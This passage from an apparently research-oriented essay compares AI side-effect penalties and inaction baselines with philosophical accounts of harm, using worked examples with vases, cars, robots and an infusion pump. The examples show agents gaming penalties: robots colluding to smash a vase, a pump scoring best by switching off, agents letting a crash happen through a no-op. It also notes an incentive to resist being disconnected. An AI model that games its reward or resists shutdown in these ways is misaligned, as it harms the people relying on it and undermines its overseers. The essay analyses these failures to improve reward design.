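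The doomed vase example depends on the coincidence that the robot comes along just before the shelf gives way, whereas on the road the no-op would cause a disaster at any time. The same must be true of any job that an agent can't safely stop halfway. If a surgical robot stopped in the middle of an operation, the patient might bleed to death, so a nicked nerve would add little to a penalty measured from that outcome.

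Like the car at the red light, the driving agent has already been penalised. When it first pulled away, the penalty covered everything a crash would ruin, including the coffee, so ruining any of these things later adds little further penalty.

Here the choice between the two inaction baselines matters, as it did for the swinging crate. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the car would still be parked with the coffee in its cup, so the initial inaction baseline penalises the spill in full. That baseline doesn't help with the falling vase, because the vase would have fallen even if the robot had never moved. The road-following baseline that Krakovna and colleagues propose would also penalise the spill, but they say it is hard to define without reference to the task.

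### Is the low charge a mistake?

A vase that would have stood for only one more step isn't worth much to its owner, so 5% of the full penalty may be about right. Hanna similarly holds that Batman's heart attack is harmful in one respect, but not overall unless it is more painful than the cannonball would have been. Even Bradley grants that Batman probably wouldn't care which of the two killed him if he knew he was about to die either way.

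Immerman accepts the same conclusion for a murder. Two rival gangs order their members to kill a politician. One gangster kills him, knowing that the other gang would have done it otherwise. On the worse-than-nothing account, the killer did not harm the politician. Immerman admits that this looks wrong at first, but points out that if somebody is about to die and you kill them slightly less painfully than they would have died, many people would say you haven't harmed them. It would then be strange if killing them exactly as they would have died were a huge harm.

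Ordinary judgements don't settle the matter, because they differ between cases with the same structure. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, compares three such cases. In the first, a fielder catches a baseball heading towards two astronauts on the moon, but the ball would have fallen to the ground anyway. People deny that the catch protected the astronauts. In the second, a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, who falls ill from the drink. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons, and people deny that the first guest did any harm. In the third, a loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do the same. People agree that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper. Northcott concludes that it is too early to reject counterfactual accounts on the basis of such cases.

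This seems a good reason not to demand the full penalty for every vase that would have broken anyway. The low penalty is more worrying when the forecast is wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the owner will catch the vase as it falls. With $n=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the correct penalty is $1-0.7\times0.95$, or about 0.34. A robot whose model leaves out this chance will receive a penalty of 0.05, and once it has smashed the vase, nobody can show that the forecast was wrong.

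### Blocking a path

Leaving some of the consequences of inaction out of the baseline can restore the full penalty. Richens and colleagues do this with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. For the two thieves, let $A$ be 1 if Alice robs Bob, $E$ be 1 if Eve robs him, and $B$ be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. Eve robs Bob exactly when Alice doesn't, so $E=1-A$. Bob has his clubs only if neither robs him.

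Richens and colleagues' basic measure of harm, which they call the total harm, is in a deterministic case the truncated difference between Bob's utility under the default action and his actual utility. The default action here is Alice not robbing Bob, so $A$ is set to 0. That makes $E$ equal to 1, so Bob loses his clubs anyway and the harm is 0.

Their path-specific measure blocks the arrow from $A$ to $E$. In the comparison case, Alice doesn't rob Bob, but Eve behaves as she actually did and leaves him alone. Bob keeps his clubs, so the harm is 1. This direct harm leaves out the effect that Alice's theft had on Eve. Medical researchers use the same method to find out what a drug itself does. If patients who go without the drug get extra care, researchers can leave out the path from the treatment decision to that care.

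The robot's blow directly breaks the vase and indirectly prevents it from falling. If the designer blocks the indirect path, the vase never falls in the baseline either, so the robot receives the full penalty whatever $n$ is. But a simulator that only moves the room forward one step at a time can't supply this baseline. Someone has to represent the fall as a separate variable and decide that the robot gets no credit for preventing it.

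Blocking a causal path also stops other people's kindness from cancelling a harm. Suppose Alice steals some money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. The total harm of the theft is 0, but the direct harm is the whole sum, because it excludes the path through Eve's gift. Someone else's repair can also reduce a side-effect penalty. If a robot breaks a vase and the owner replaces it $m$ steps later, the penalty with an inaction rollout is $1-\gamma^m$, the same as if the vase would have fallen after $m$ steps anyway.

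In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that this method gives the modeller too much freedom, because Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that choosing the paths is part of posing the question, just as researchers running a medical trial have to choose which treatment to use as the comparison. They don't think a definition of harm should settle that choice. They do suggest leaving out paths that run through other agents' actions when the aim is to find the harm in an act itself. This covers the case of Eve but not that of the shelf, because a shelf isn't an agent.

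### Holding events fixed

Beckers and colleagues start from a theory of actual causation, an account of when one particular event caused another, instead of asking the modeller to pick paths. The simplest test is whether the effect would have happened without the cause, but that test fails in cases of preemption. Their definition therefore lets the other events in the model stay as they actually were.

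Suppose that an action $x$ and an outcome $o$ both actually happened. Then $x$ rather than an alternative $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$ if, with some set of other variables held at their actual values, switching from $x$ to $x'$ would have led to $o'$. If a cause has several parts, none of them may be superfluous. When the set is empty, this is the simple but-for test.

The definition of harm adds a utility $u$ for each outcome and a default utility $d$, a level below which an outcome can count as harmful. The action $x$ harms a person if two conditions hold:

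- **H1:** $u(o)<d$, so the actual outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2:** For some alternative $x'$ and some outcome $o'$ with $u(o')>u(o)$, $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The action strictly harms the person if it also meets a third condition for that same alternative:

- **H3:** $u(o)\le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is what $x'$ would really have led to, with nothing held fixed.

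For Batman, the model needs to separate the two ways of dying. He dies if his heart stops or if the cannonball kills him, and the cannonball can kill him only if his heart is still beating when it hits. It didn't kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. So the heart attack caused his death, which satisfies H2. If the default is being alive, H1 holds too. H3 also holds, because without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, which is no better and no worse. Since all three conditions hold, the heart attack strictly harms him.

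The same reasoning covers a case that Beckers and colleagues take from warfare. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugee camp by mistake. The refugees would have died either way, so a penalty that compared the number of survivors with the number after a no-op would be zero, but on this definition the drone still harmed them.

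The definition has problems of its own. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier who is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the first sharpshooter would have thwarted any real attempt. The definition also doesn't count the theft that Eve compensated for as harm. Bob ends up with as much money as he started with, so H1 isn't met unless the modeller sets Bob's default higher than anything Bob had reason to expect.

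A designer would have trouble computing it as well. If each of 20 variables can be held fixed or not, there are about a million sets to check for every alternative action. Beckers and colleagues expect real disputes about harm to need only small models. That may be true in a courtroom, but an agent in training would need an answer at every step.

### The car and the fence

Car designers face this question, and Beckers and colleagues discuss it in detail. In their example, an autonomous car approaches a stationary car on a motorway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the standard allows drivers 10 seconds to react and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less than doing nothing would have. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, with a default utility of 1.

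Hitting the fence harmed Bob, because he is unhurt if we remove the swerve and hold fixed the fact that he didn't hit the other car. But the harm isn't strict, because without the swerve he would actually have ended up at 0. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and say it was justified. Bob disagrees, because he thinks he could have steered round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.

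Setting a penalty requires knowing how much harm an action caused, as well as whether it caused any. *Quantifying Harm*, by the same three researchers, defines the harm relative to an alternative as $\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)$ and takes the largest such value as the amount of harm. Applying this formula to the car's two original options gives a surprising result.

| Penalty based on | Steer into the fence | Do nothing |
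|---|---|---|
| Truncated difference from a no-op | 0 | 0 |
| Harm (H1 and H2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strict harm only (H1 to H3) | 0 | 0.5 |

If the car is penalised for harm, steering into the fence is penalised as much as letting Bob crash. Hitting the fence leaves him 0.5 worse off than if he were unhurt, and doing nothing leaves him 0.5 worse off than if he had hit the fence. Any small extra penalty, such as one for damaging the fence, would make the car choose the worse crash. If the car is penalised only for strict harm, it steers into the fence, as it should. If the car can also alert Bob, and Bob is right, the harm is 0.5 for hitting the fence, 1 for doing nothing and 0 for alerting him.

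Strict harm therefore looks like the better basis for a penalty, but it doesn't help with every choice. In another of their examples, an agent can save either of two children but not both. Whichever child the agent saves, if we hold that child's survival fixed and imagine the agent saving the other child instead, both children live. So each choice is a strict harm to the agent, who cares equally about both.

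### A stolen dollar and a merciful shot

Any method that penalises preempted damage will also penalise some acts that prevent something worse. Richens and colleagues show this with two stories. In the first, Bob has \$2. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a better thief, is also stalking him. Alice steals \$1 first, which puts Bob on his guard and prevents Eve from stealing the full \$2. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death.

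Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Yet the same equations describe both stories. In each, Alice acts if Eve is there, her act always succeeds, and Eve acts only if Alice hasn't. Bob's outcome is scored 2 if he keeps everything, 1 after Alice's act and 0 after Eve's.

| | Actual outcome | Alice does nothing | Alice does nothing and Eve still holds back | Total harm | Direct harm | Common verdict |
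|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Harm |
| Shooting | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No harm |

Total harm gives the right verdict on the shooting but not the theft, and direct harm does the reverse. The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* also fails to get both cases right, because it counts each act as a harm but not a strict harm. No rule that uses only the equations and the scores can get both right.

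Richens and colleagues respond by using direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. They justify the difference by Alice's purpose, because she fired to spare Bob the torture. A judge could sensibly consider her purpose, but it is much harder to build into a penalty. In both stories Alice acts because Eve is there, and only her aim is different. A designer would have to know what the agent was trying to achieve before deciding how much to penalise it.

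A designer who can't tell has to choose which mistake to accept. A robot penalised for total harm will take the dollar whenever it gains anything by it. A robot penalised for direct harm will leave the dollar alone, but it will also hesitate to push you out of the way of a car, like the robot in Near Accident that was penalised only for the worsening it caused. The second mistake might seem safer with a household robot, which will break things much more often than it rescues people, but it could be fatal with an autonomous car, which has to choose the lesser of two crashes.

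### Two robots and one vase

When there are several agents, the event that would have happened anyway may be another agent's action. In Hanna's example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed her. If either shooter had held fire, she would still be dead, so neither shot made her worse off. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

Suppose two robots reach a vase at the same time from opposite sides. Each can save 1 point by going straight through, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 5. Each robot's baseline replaces only its own action with a no-op. Each robot's total depends on what the other robot does, as follows.

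| | Other robot goes round | Other robot goes through |
|---|---|---|
| This robot goes round | 0 | 0 |
| This robot goes through | −4 | 1 |

A robot that expects the other to go around the vase will go around it too. But a robot that expects the other to smash the vase should help smash it, because the vase is then broken in its baseline and the robot incurs no penalty. Both robots get more reward by smashing the vase together than by both avoiding it, so robots that learn side by side could settle on smashing it even when the penalty works exactly as designed.

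A natural repair is to treat the robots' actions as one. Derek Parfit suggested an account of plural harm along these lines, and Neil Feit later defended it. As *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* states it, a group of events harms a person if and only if it is the smallest group such that, if none of those events had occurred, the person would have been better off. The two shots together meet this condition, although neither does alone. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders. If one robot breaks the vase and the other goes round it, the first robot's action meets the condition by itself, so the second robot's action is not part of the group.

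Hanna uses the idea to explain why the heart attack was harmful to Batman in one respect: it belongs to a group of events, including those involving the cannonball, that together deprived him of his future. But Hanna reports that Feit's account doesn't help with Knight, because it implies that choking Phil benefited him overall. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* argues, more basically, that the principle relies on the wrong counterfactual comparison, and that in the cases that prompted it, even the group doesn't make the victim worse off. One can still call the group harmful, but only by giving up the idea that harming people means making a difference to how well off they are.

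Even if the group did the harm, a designer still has to decide how much to penalise each member. Immerman describes two killers who work as a team. One gives the victim a poison that causes unconsciousness, then agony and death, and the other stabs the victim before the agony begins. Each act spares the victim pain, given what the other killer does, yet together they are a murder. Immerman judges the pair of acts by asking what would have happened if neither killer had done anything, but doesn't say whether each act is harmful or how to divide the harm between them.

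Dividing the penalty equally among the robots deters them only in small groups. Two robots that smash the vase together would lose 2.5 points each, which is more than the 1 point each saves by smashing it. Ten robots would lose only 0.5 each, so each would still gain. To remove the incentive in groups of any size, the designer has to penalise every member for the whole vase, so that ten robots lose 50 points between them for damage worth 5.

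Plural harm doesn't distinguish the theft from the shooting either. In the model the two stories share, Alice acts only because Eve is there. Without Eve, Bob would have kept his two dollars in the first story and his life in the second. The smallest group is therefore Eve's presence alone, so under this principle neither Alice's theft nor her shot counts as harming Bob.

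## Can an agent do harm by doing nothing?

In a case from Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. If Batman hadn't changed his mind, Robin would have received the clubs and been happy with them. The usual counterfactual account therefore implies that Batman harmed Robin, though most people would say he merely failed to benefit him. Immerman uses the case to introduce the omission problem, the difficulty of distinguishing harming someone from failing to benefit them.

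The usual account doesn't treat every withheld benefit as a harm. In one of Hanna's examples, Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have forgotten the idea, so the decision may not have left Robin worse off. The golf clubs are different because Batman already meant to give them away.

One might defend the usual account by saying that Batman didn't act, so there is no act to call harmful. Immerman answers with a variant in which Batman gives the clubs to the Joker, which is clearly an act but still doesn't seem to harm Robin. The worse-than-nothing account gives the natural answer in both versions, because Robin ends up as he would have if Batman had done nothing.

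### Why the no-op costs nothing

Side-effect penalties with an inaction baseline avoid the omission problem by construction. Under the stepwise baseline, the comparison state $s_{t+1}^{(t)}$ is whatever follows from $s_t$ after a no-op. If the agent's action is itself the no-op, the actual state and the comparison state are the same, so

$$d\big(s_{t+1};\,s_{t+1}^{(t)}\big)=d(s_{t+1};\,s_{t+1})=0.$$

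An inaction rollout makes no difference when the agent does nothing, because both forecasts start from the same state. In Turner and colleagues' version, each term of the sum becomes $|Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,\varnothing)|$, which is zero for any auxiliary goals.

Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent that has never acted is always in the state $s_t^{(0)}$, so its penalty is zero at every step. (Where chance plays a part, the actual and comparison states match only if the designer assumes the same luck in both.)

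*The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) makes the same observation about people. It considers a version of the account on which someone harms you if you are worse off than you would have been if they had done nothing to you. A person who does nothing to you can't meet that condition, however badly things go for you.

*Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) describes a case called More Golf, which shows another difference between the two kinds of account. Batman has bought two sets of golf clubs, one very good and one even better. He gives Robin the very good set, and would otherwise have given him the better one. Suppose that the very good set raises Robin's welfare by 8 and the better set would raise it by 10. Suppose also that if Batman had kept both sets, it would still have been true that he would otherwise have given Robin the better one.

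| Batman's choice | Loss on the usual counterfactual account | Truncated penalty, no-op baseline | Absolute penalty, no-op baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both sets | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the very good set | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Gives the better set | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The usual account implies that Batman harms Robin by giving him a very good set of clubs, which is hard to believe. The truncated penalty avoids this implication. The absolute penalty is highest for the most generous choice and zero for keeping everything.

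### The lifeguard and the dog

The equation above holds in every state of the world, including one in which somebody is drowning. If a robot lifeguard and a pool-cleaning robot both stand still while a swimmer drowns, each receives a penalty of zero. If either had held her underwater, it would have received the full penalty for her death.

Immerman discusses a human case of this kind, in which you are supposed to be watching your niece at the beach but ignore her, and she drowns. He also considers Bob, who adopts a dog and then neglects it. On the worse-than-nothing account, Bob doesn't harm the dog, because neglecting it is a way of doing nothing to it.

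The usual counterfactual account isn't reliable about neglect either. If Bob would otherwise have abused the dog, the account implies that his neglect benefited the dog. It also implies that a robot lifeguard whose training left it with no tendency to rescue anyone does no harm by letting a swimmer drown, because the robot's next-best plan would have had the same result.

The test worlds used for side-effect penalties barely address this problem. In one world Turner and colleagues used, the agent earns 1 point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the experimenters subtract 2 from its hidden score if it then puts the vase back. An agent scores 1 if it rescues the vase, −1 if it rescues the vase and puts it back, and 0 if it never touches it. The vase is lost in both of the last two cases, but the agent loses points only for putting it back, so the scoring treats letting the vase go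 as a mere failure to benefit. That seems reasonable for a vase nobody had asked the agent to look after before the run began.

Their experiments also show that a penalty can make inaction the best choice. Reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equals its weight $\lambda$, which leaves a total of $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Nobody in those worlds depended on the agent, so the only loss from its inaction was the reward for the task.

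### A car that nobody is driving

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it can be disastrous for an agent that has to keep something under control. If an agent driving on a motorway stops steering, the car will probably crash. In the earlier winding-road example, the expected crash lowered the penalty for spilling the coffee. Here the agent lets the crash happen by choosing the no-op, and it receives no penalty for doing so.

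Lindner and colleagues think this is especially a problem for the stepwise baseline, which starts from the car's latest position. Starting from the beginning of the run doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. The two baselines then treat the crash as follows.

| Baseline | The agent pulled away from the kerb itself | The agent took over at speed |
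|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollout | Penalty on pulling away, whether or not the agent later stops steering | No penalty |
| Initial inaction | Penalty when the car crashes | No penalty |

In the takeover case, neither baseline penalises the agent for the crash. The human driver accelerated, and the agent only stopped steering. A penalty that uses the absolute difference even penalises the agent for keeping the car on the road, because the car crashes in the initial inaction baseline.

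One possible fix is to replace the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that has to be solved before designers can use side-effect penalties in those applications.

### An infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up. Her health is now 9. Over the next hour it will stay at 9 if the pump gives the prescribed dose, but fall to 6 if it gives half the dose, to 2 if it does nothing, and to 1 if it gives a double dose. The pump's reward is 2 for the prescribed dose and 0 otherwise. With $\beta=1$ and a penalty that measures her health directly, the pump's totals are as follows.

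| Action | Her health | Truncated difference from the no-op (2) | Absolute difference from the no-op (2) | Absolute difference from the starting state (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed dose | 9 | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| Half dose | 6 | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Double dose | 1 | −1 | −1 | −8 |

If the penalty is the absolute difference from the no-op, the pump scores best by switching itself off. An overdose ranks second, because it leaves the patient close to where neglect would have left her, and the prescribed dose ranks last.

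The designer could reduce $\beta$ to below about 0.29, so that the prescribed dose scores higher than doing nothing ($2-7\beta>0$). But the penalty for a double dose would then be less than 0.3 points, which would do little to keep the pump from poisoning her.

Designers use the absolute difference to discourage agents from evading shutdown, but it is a strange choice for a pump. It penalises the health that the patient keeps in the same way as the abilities that an agent keeps by staying switched on.

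With the truncated difference, the pump treats her, but only because of the task reward. If running the motor reduced its reward by 3 points, it would stop, and the penalty would not prevent this. The truncated penalty is also zero whenever her health stays above 2, so a pump that gave the right dose but let air into the line, reducing her health to 5, would incur no penalty.

In Johansson and Risberg's main objection to the worse-than-nothing account, a benefit similarly masks a harm. Alexandra kicks Brianna fairly hard while singing her a very nice song, and the song gives Brianna more pleasure than the kick gives her pain. If Alexandra had done nothing to her, Brianna would have missed the song and been worse off overall. The account therefore implies that the kick did not harm her. The pump's treatment can likewise offset an injury that the pump causes at the same time.

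The starting-state baseline ranks all four options correctly because it preserves the state the pump is there to maintain. It would do badly if the patient began to recover by herself, as in Delayed Recovery.

### Is neglect a harm?

Immerman accepts that neglect isn't a harm but denies that this excuses it. Neglect can be one of the worst ways of failing to benefit someone, because it usually involves a lot of suffering and often breaks an obligation that the person responsible had taken on. He compares Caroline, who accidentally steps on a stranger's foot, with David, who sees a child drowning in a pond and doesn't care enough to help. David's failure to help is far worse than what Caroline does, even though only Caroline harms someone. Immerman's view requires only that harming is worse than failing to benefit when other things are equal.

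He applies the same reasoning to bodily organs. In a footnote, he says that if his heart exploded and killed him, this would count as a failure to help him, assuming the explosion was no worse for him than the heart simply stopping. A pump that stops would likewise count as failing to help.

A designer can take a similar approach. The penalty covers damage, and the task reward covers whatever the agent is supposed to do, so the reward should give the lifeguard a reason to rescue swimmers. This works if the designer can list everything people rely on the agent for, but that is at least as hard as listing everything the agent might damage. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for moving boxes, and the staff have come to rely on it to push the freezer door shut as it passes. If it stops doing so, the food will spoil, and neither the reward nor the penalty will reflect the loss.

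Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, keeps the usual counterfactual account but separates the existence of a harm from responsibility for it. As Carlson and colleagues explain the view, an agent does harm only if it is causally or morally responsible for a harm that somebody suffers. Causal responsibility requires a significant contribution to the chain of events that leads to the harm. An agent is morally responsible if it breaks an obligation in causing the harm, or fails in an obligation to prevent the harm or make it less severe. Robin does suffer a harm, but Batman was passive and owed him nothing, so Batman didn't do harm. (Had Robin already paid for the clubs, the verdict would probably change.)

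This view fits the two robots at the pool well. The lifeguard had a duty to prevent the drowning and the cleaner had none, so only the lifeguard does harm by standing still. Carlson and colleagues raise three objections to it, however:

- If Batman's decision is a harm to Robin, and Batman is the one who makes it, it is very odd to deny that he does harm. Anyone who gives a kick thereby kicks.
- The view seems to need "negative" events, such as Robin's not being happier than he is. If there are such events, people suffer harm whenever they miss out on something. Even someone who receives \$50 suffers a harm by not receiving \$1,000.
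- In More Golf, the view implies that Batman does harm by giving Robin the very good clubs, but would have done none by keeping both sets.

The third objection seems the strongest, because it concerns the choice between acting and doing nothing. A designer who adopted the view would penalise an agent for giving an imperfect gift but not for refusing to give anything.

Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, accepts the usual account's implication that cases like the golf clubs are real harms. Feit calls them preventive harms and argues that we can explain away the feeling that nobody has been harmed. Hanna supports the same verdict by arguing that the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit, and does this only by changing Batman's mind. If the Joker's persuasion harms Robin, so does Batman's change of mind, since both affect Robin in the same way.

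Hanna supports the claim about the Joker with a more serious case. You are bringing someone a medicine she will die without, I steal it from you, and she dies. I have clearly harmed her, though all I did was keep a benefit from reaching her. With a no-op baseline, a robot that steals the medicine is penalized for her death, but a courier robot that never sets off with it is not, even though it also keeps the medicine from her.

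If failures to benefit are harms, harm is very common, and much of it can't matter a great deal morally. Feit argues that this is consistent with several plausible views of harm's importance. Hanna separates the size of a harm from its moral weight. If Batman had meant to give Robin a fortune, keeping it would be a large harm, but he still might not have a strong reason to give it away. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that Feit's defence fails.

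Hanna's distinction suggests penalising harmful omissions at a lower rate than harmful acts. But under a no-op baseline, every omission has a measured effect of zero, so the penalty is zero at any rate, and a designer would need a different baseline.

### Idle, or never deployed

In the comments on the 2020 post on baselines, adamShimi thought that killing somebody by doing nothing feels different from doing nothing while nobody dies, and wondered whether impact measures could reflect this difference. Vika replied that impact measures don't involve judgements of this kind, and compared an idle agent with one that was never deployed, which isn't responsible if somebody dies.

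Vika also suspected that some of the intuition comes from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would still arise if we spoke instead of someone dying while you do nothing. That rewording makes the pool-cleaning robot example much less compelling. It works less well for the pump, because if a patient died while her pump did nothing, people would still want to know why.

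adamShimi also suggested comparing both outcomes with the current state, since killing a pedestrian is probably a bigger change than braking. This works for the pump, as the last column of its table shows. But it brings back Turner's worry about shutdown: a pump penalised for any departure from the present would have a reason to stop a nurse from disconnecting it when the treatment was over.

The reply about deployment seems right for an agent that nobody relies on. But when an agent has already been entrusted with a task, being idle and being absent can have different results, as they did for the hospital's delivery robot. Without the pump, a nurse would have given the injections by hand, and the patient's health would have been, say, 8. If the truncated difference uses that outcome as the baseline, the prescribed dose has a penalty of 0 and doing nothing has a penalty of 6, so the pump's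 failure to act does count as part of its impact.

In one of Johansson and Risberg's earlier counterexamples to Immerman, Phil asks Bobby Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have gone into the wrong building and met Knight's brother, who would have choked him instead. The worse-than-nothing account therefore implies that Knight didn't harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg now concede that one could defend this verdict on the grounds that Phil was already on his way to the brother and would have got there even if Knight had been absent.

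The patient's decline fails that test. She has no nurse at her bedside because she has a pump. Nobody is steering the car because the human driver handed over control, and the swimmers may have gone into the water because they saw a lifeguard. In each case, people changed their behaviour when the agent took on the task, so its inaction leaves them worse off than if it had never been there.

A designer could allow for this by treating acceptance of the task as an act. In the takeover case, the run would begin just before the handover, and the no-op would mean declining it, so the human would keep driving. The initial inaction baseline would then be a car under human control, and letting it crash would incur the full penalty. Immerman's account can treat Bob's dog the same way. If adopting and neglecting the dog count as a single act, doing nothing means not adopting it, in which case the dog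 might have found a better home. None of these authors proposes this solution.

This repair wouldn't work with the stepwise baseline because, as at the red light, the agent would incur the penalty at the start, no matter how well it drove afterward. The repair also requires predicting what people would have done without the agent, which is harder than predicting what follows from a no-op.

Even a perfect forecast would leave some neglect unpenalized. In a remote clinic with no nurse, the patient would have had no treatment without the pump, so her health would have fallen to 2 anyway. The pump could then stop without penalty, even if her doctor had told her that it would keep her alive. Under Klocksiem's condition, the pump would still be responsible if a pump can have obligations, but the designer would first have to specify its obligations to her.

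## Would a baseline of normal or required conduct do better?

When the pump in the remote clinic stops, its patient becomes worse off than people on such a pump normally are, and worse off than she should be given her doctor's promise. A no-op baseline includes neither comparison. The pump harms her on the normal-course account because pumps normally keep running, and on the entitlement account because somebody owed her the treatment.

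### What people expect and what they are due

Robert Nozick used a normal baseline in 1969 to separate threats from offers. *Coercion* (2026), a set of ethics course notes, explains that on this view you threaten people if your proposal makes the consequences of one of their options worse than they would normally be. A mugger who demands your wallet at gunpoint makes keeping it much worse than usual. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* notes that theories of this kind can set the baseline by what the victim expects, what she wants or what she has a right to. All three give the same result in a mugging, since the victim expects to keep her money, wants to keep it and has a right to it.

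The normal and moral baselines give different results in two of Nozick's examples. In the first, a slave owner who beats a man every day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the man does some task. This is an offer compared with the man's normal day but a threat compared with what morality requires, and Nozick calls it a threat. In the second, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for \$20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. Nozick calls this a threat too, although morally the supplier should sell no drugs at all. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that Nozick has switched from the moral baseline to the normal one. Nozick's rule is to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers, which is no beating for the enslaved man and the usual price for the addict.

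Joseph Raz applied the moral baseline to harm itself. In a passage quoted in Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, he argues that you can harm people by denying them what is due to them, even if they end up no worse off than before. He compares how well off they are with how well off they should be by then. The moral-minimum account that Immerman discusses works the same way. Nodding calmly at a stranger or ignoring him would meet the minimum, choking him would fall short of it, and giving him a kidney would go beyond it.

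Both accounts handle cases that a no-op baseline gets wrong. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice is a clerk in a golf shop who doesn't hand over the clubs that Bob has paid for. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. The harm Alice does is then 0 if the default action is to keep the clubs, but 1 if the default is to hand them over, as a clerk should.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* adds two cases in which nobody has paid. In one, Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for his caddy, Robin, at the start of every season, but this year he buys none. In the other, a customer leaves a waiter no tip. This sounds like a harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

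| Case | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the normal course | Compared with what is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps clubs he had thought of giving away | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| The clerk keeps Bob's prepaid clubs | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Batman buys his caddy no clubs this season | No harm | Harm | Debatable |
| No tip in the United States | No harm | Harm | Debatable |
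| No tip in Europe | No harm | No harm | No harm |

The last column is debatable for the caddy and the American waiter because a custom doesn't always create a debt. Beckers and colleagues don't need to settle this, since their account lets the modeller set the default utility by custom or by obligation. They point out that Batman's gift and the tip have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. Someone therefore has to specify the custom, because neither a formula that uses only actions and outcomes nor a simulator that only predicts what follows from a no-op can distinguish the two cases.

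### A competent policy in place of the no-op

A designer would build either account into an agent by replacing the no-op with a policy for ordinary or proper behaviour. In the discussion of Vika's 2020 post, Alex Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the stepwise baseline in every state. This policy would represent what should normally happen, and the agent would look for ways to improve on it. The road-following car, the expert's safe policy and the clinical guideline are versions of the same idea.

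Here is one way to turn the suggestion into a formula. Let $W(s)$ measure how well people will fare if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ runs from state $s$ onward. Let $W(s,a)$ measure how well they will fare if the agent takes action $a$ first and $\pi_0$ runs after that. The truncated penalty is

$$\max\big(W(s)-W(s,a),\,0\big).$$

If $\pi_0$ always takes the no-op, this is the stepwise inaction baseline with a rollout. A baseline with a competent $\pi_0$ avoids several of the earlier failures.

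On the winding road, the forecast no longer includes a crash, so an agent that spills the coffee gets the full penalty. At the red light, the driver in the forecast brakes, so pulling away from the kerb carries no penalty for the pedestrian's death. The agent gets that penalty only if it drives past the last point where $\pi_0$ could have stopped. Driving through the light then scores $10-\beta$ and stopping scores 9, so the agent stops if $\beta$ is above 1. With a no-op baseline, driving through always scored higher than stopping.

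This baseline also gives the right result for the poisoned drink. If $\pi_0$ would knock the glass away, poisoning the drink incurs a penalty of 0.05, for the slight injury. Knocking the glass away then adds nothing, while letting you drink adds 0.95. The infusion pump would incur a penalty of 7 for stopping and 4 for letting air into the line, which went unpenalized under the truncated no-op penalty.

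However, $\pi_0$ must already be quite capable, because the agent isn't penalized for damage that $\pi_0$ would also cause. Consider again the agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If $\pi_0$ closes doors behind it, the agent is penalized for leaving the door open and letting the wind break the vase. If $\pi_0$ is too simple to close doors, the vase breaks in the baseline too, and the agent can leave the door open without penalty.

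Using a competent policy as the baseline doesn't help with a vase that is about to fall by itself. The policy would go round the vase, which would then fall $n$ steps later, so the penalty for smashing it is still only $1-\gamma^n$. Likewise, if Alice had done her duty and left Bob alone, Eve would have stolen his clubs.

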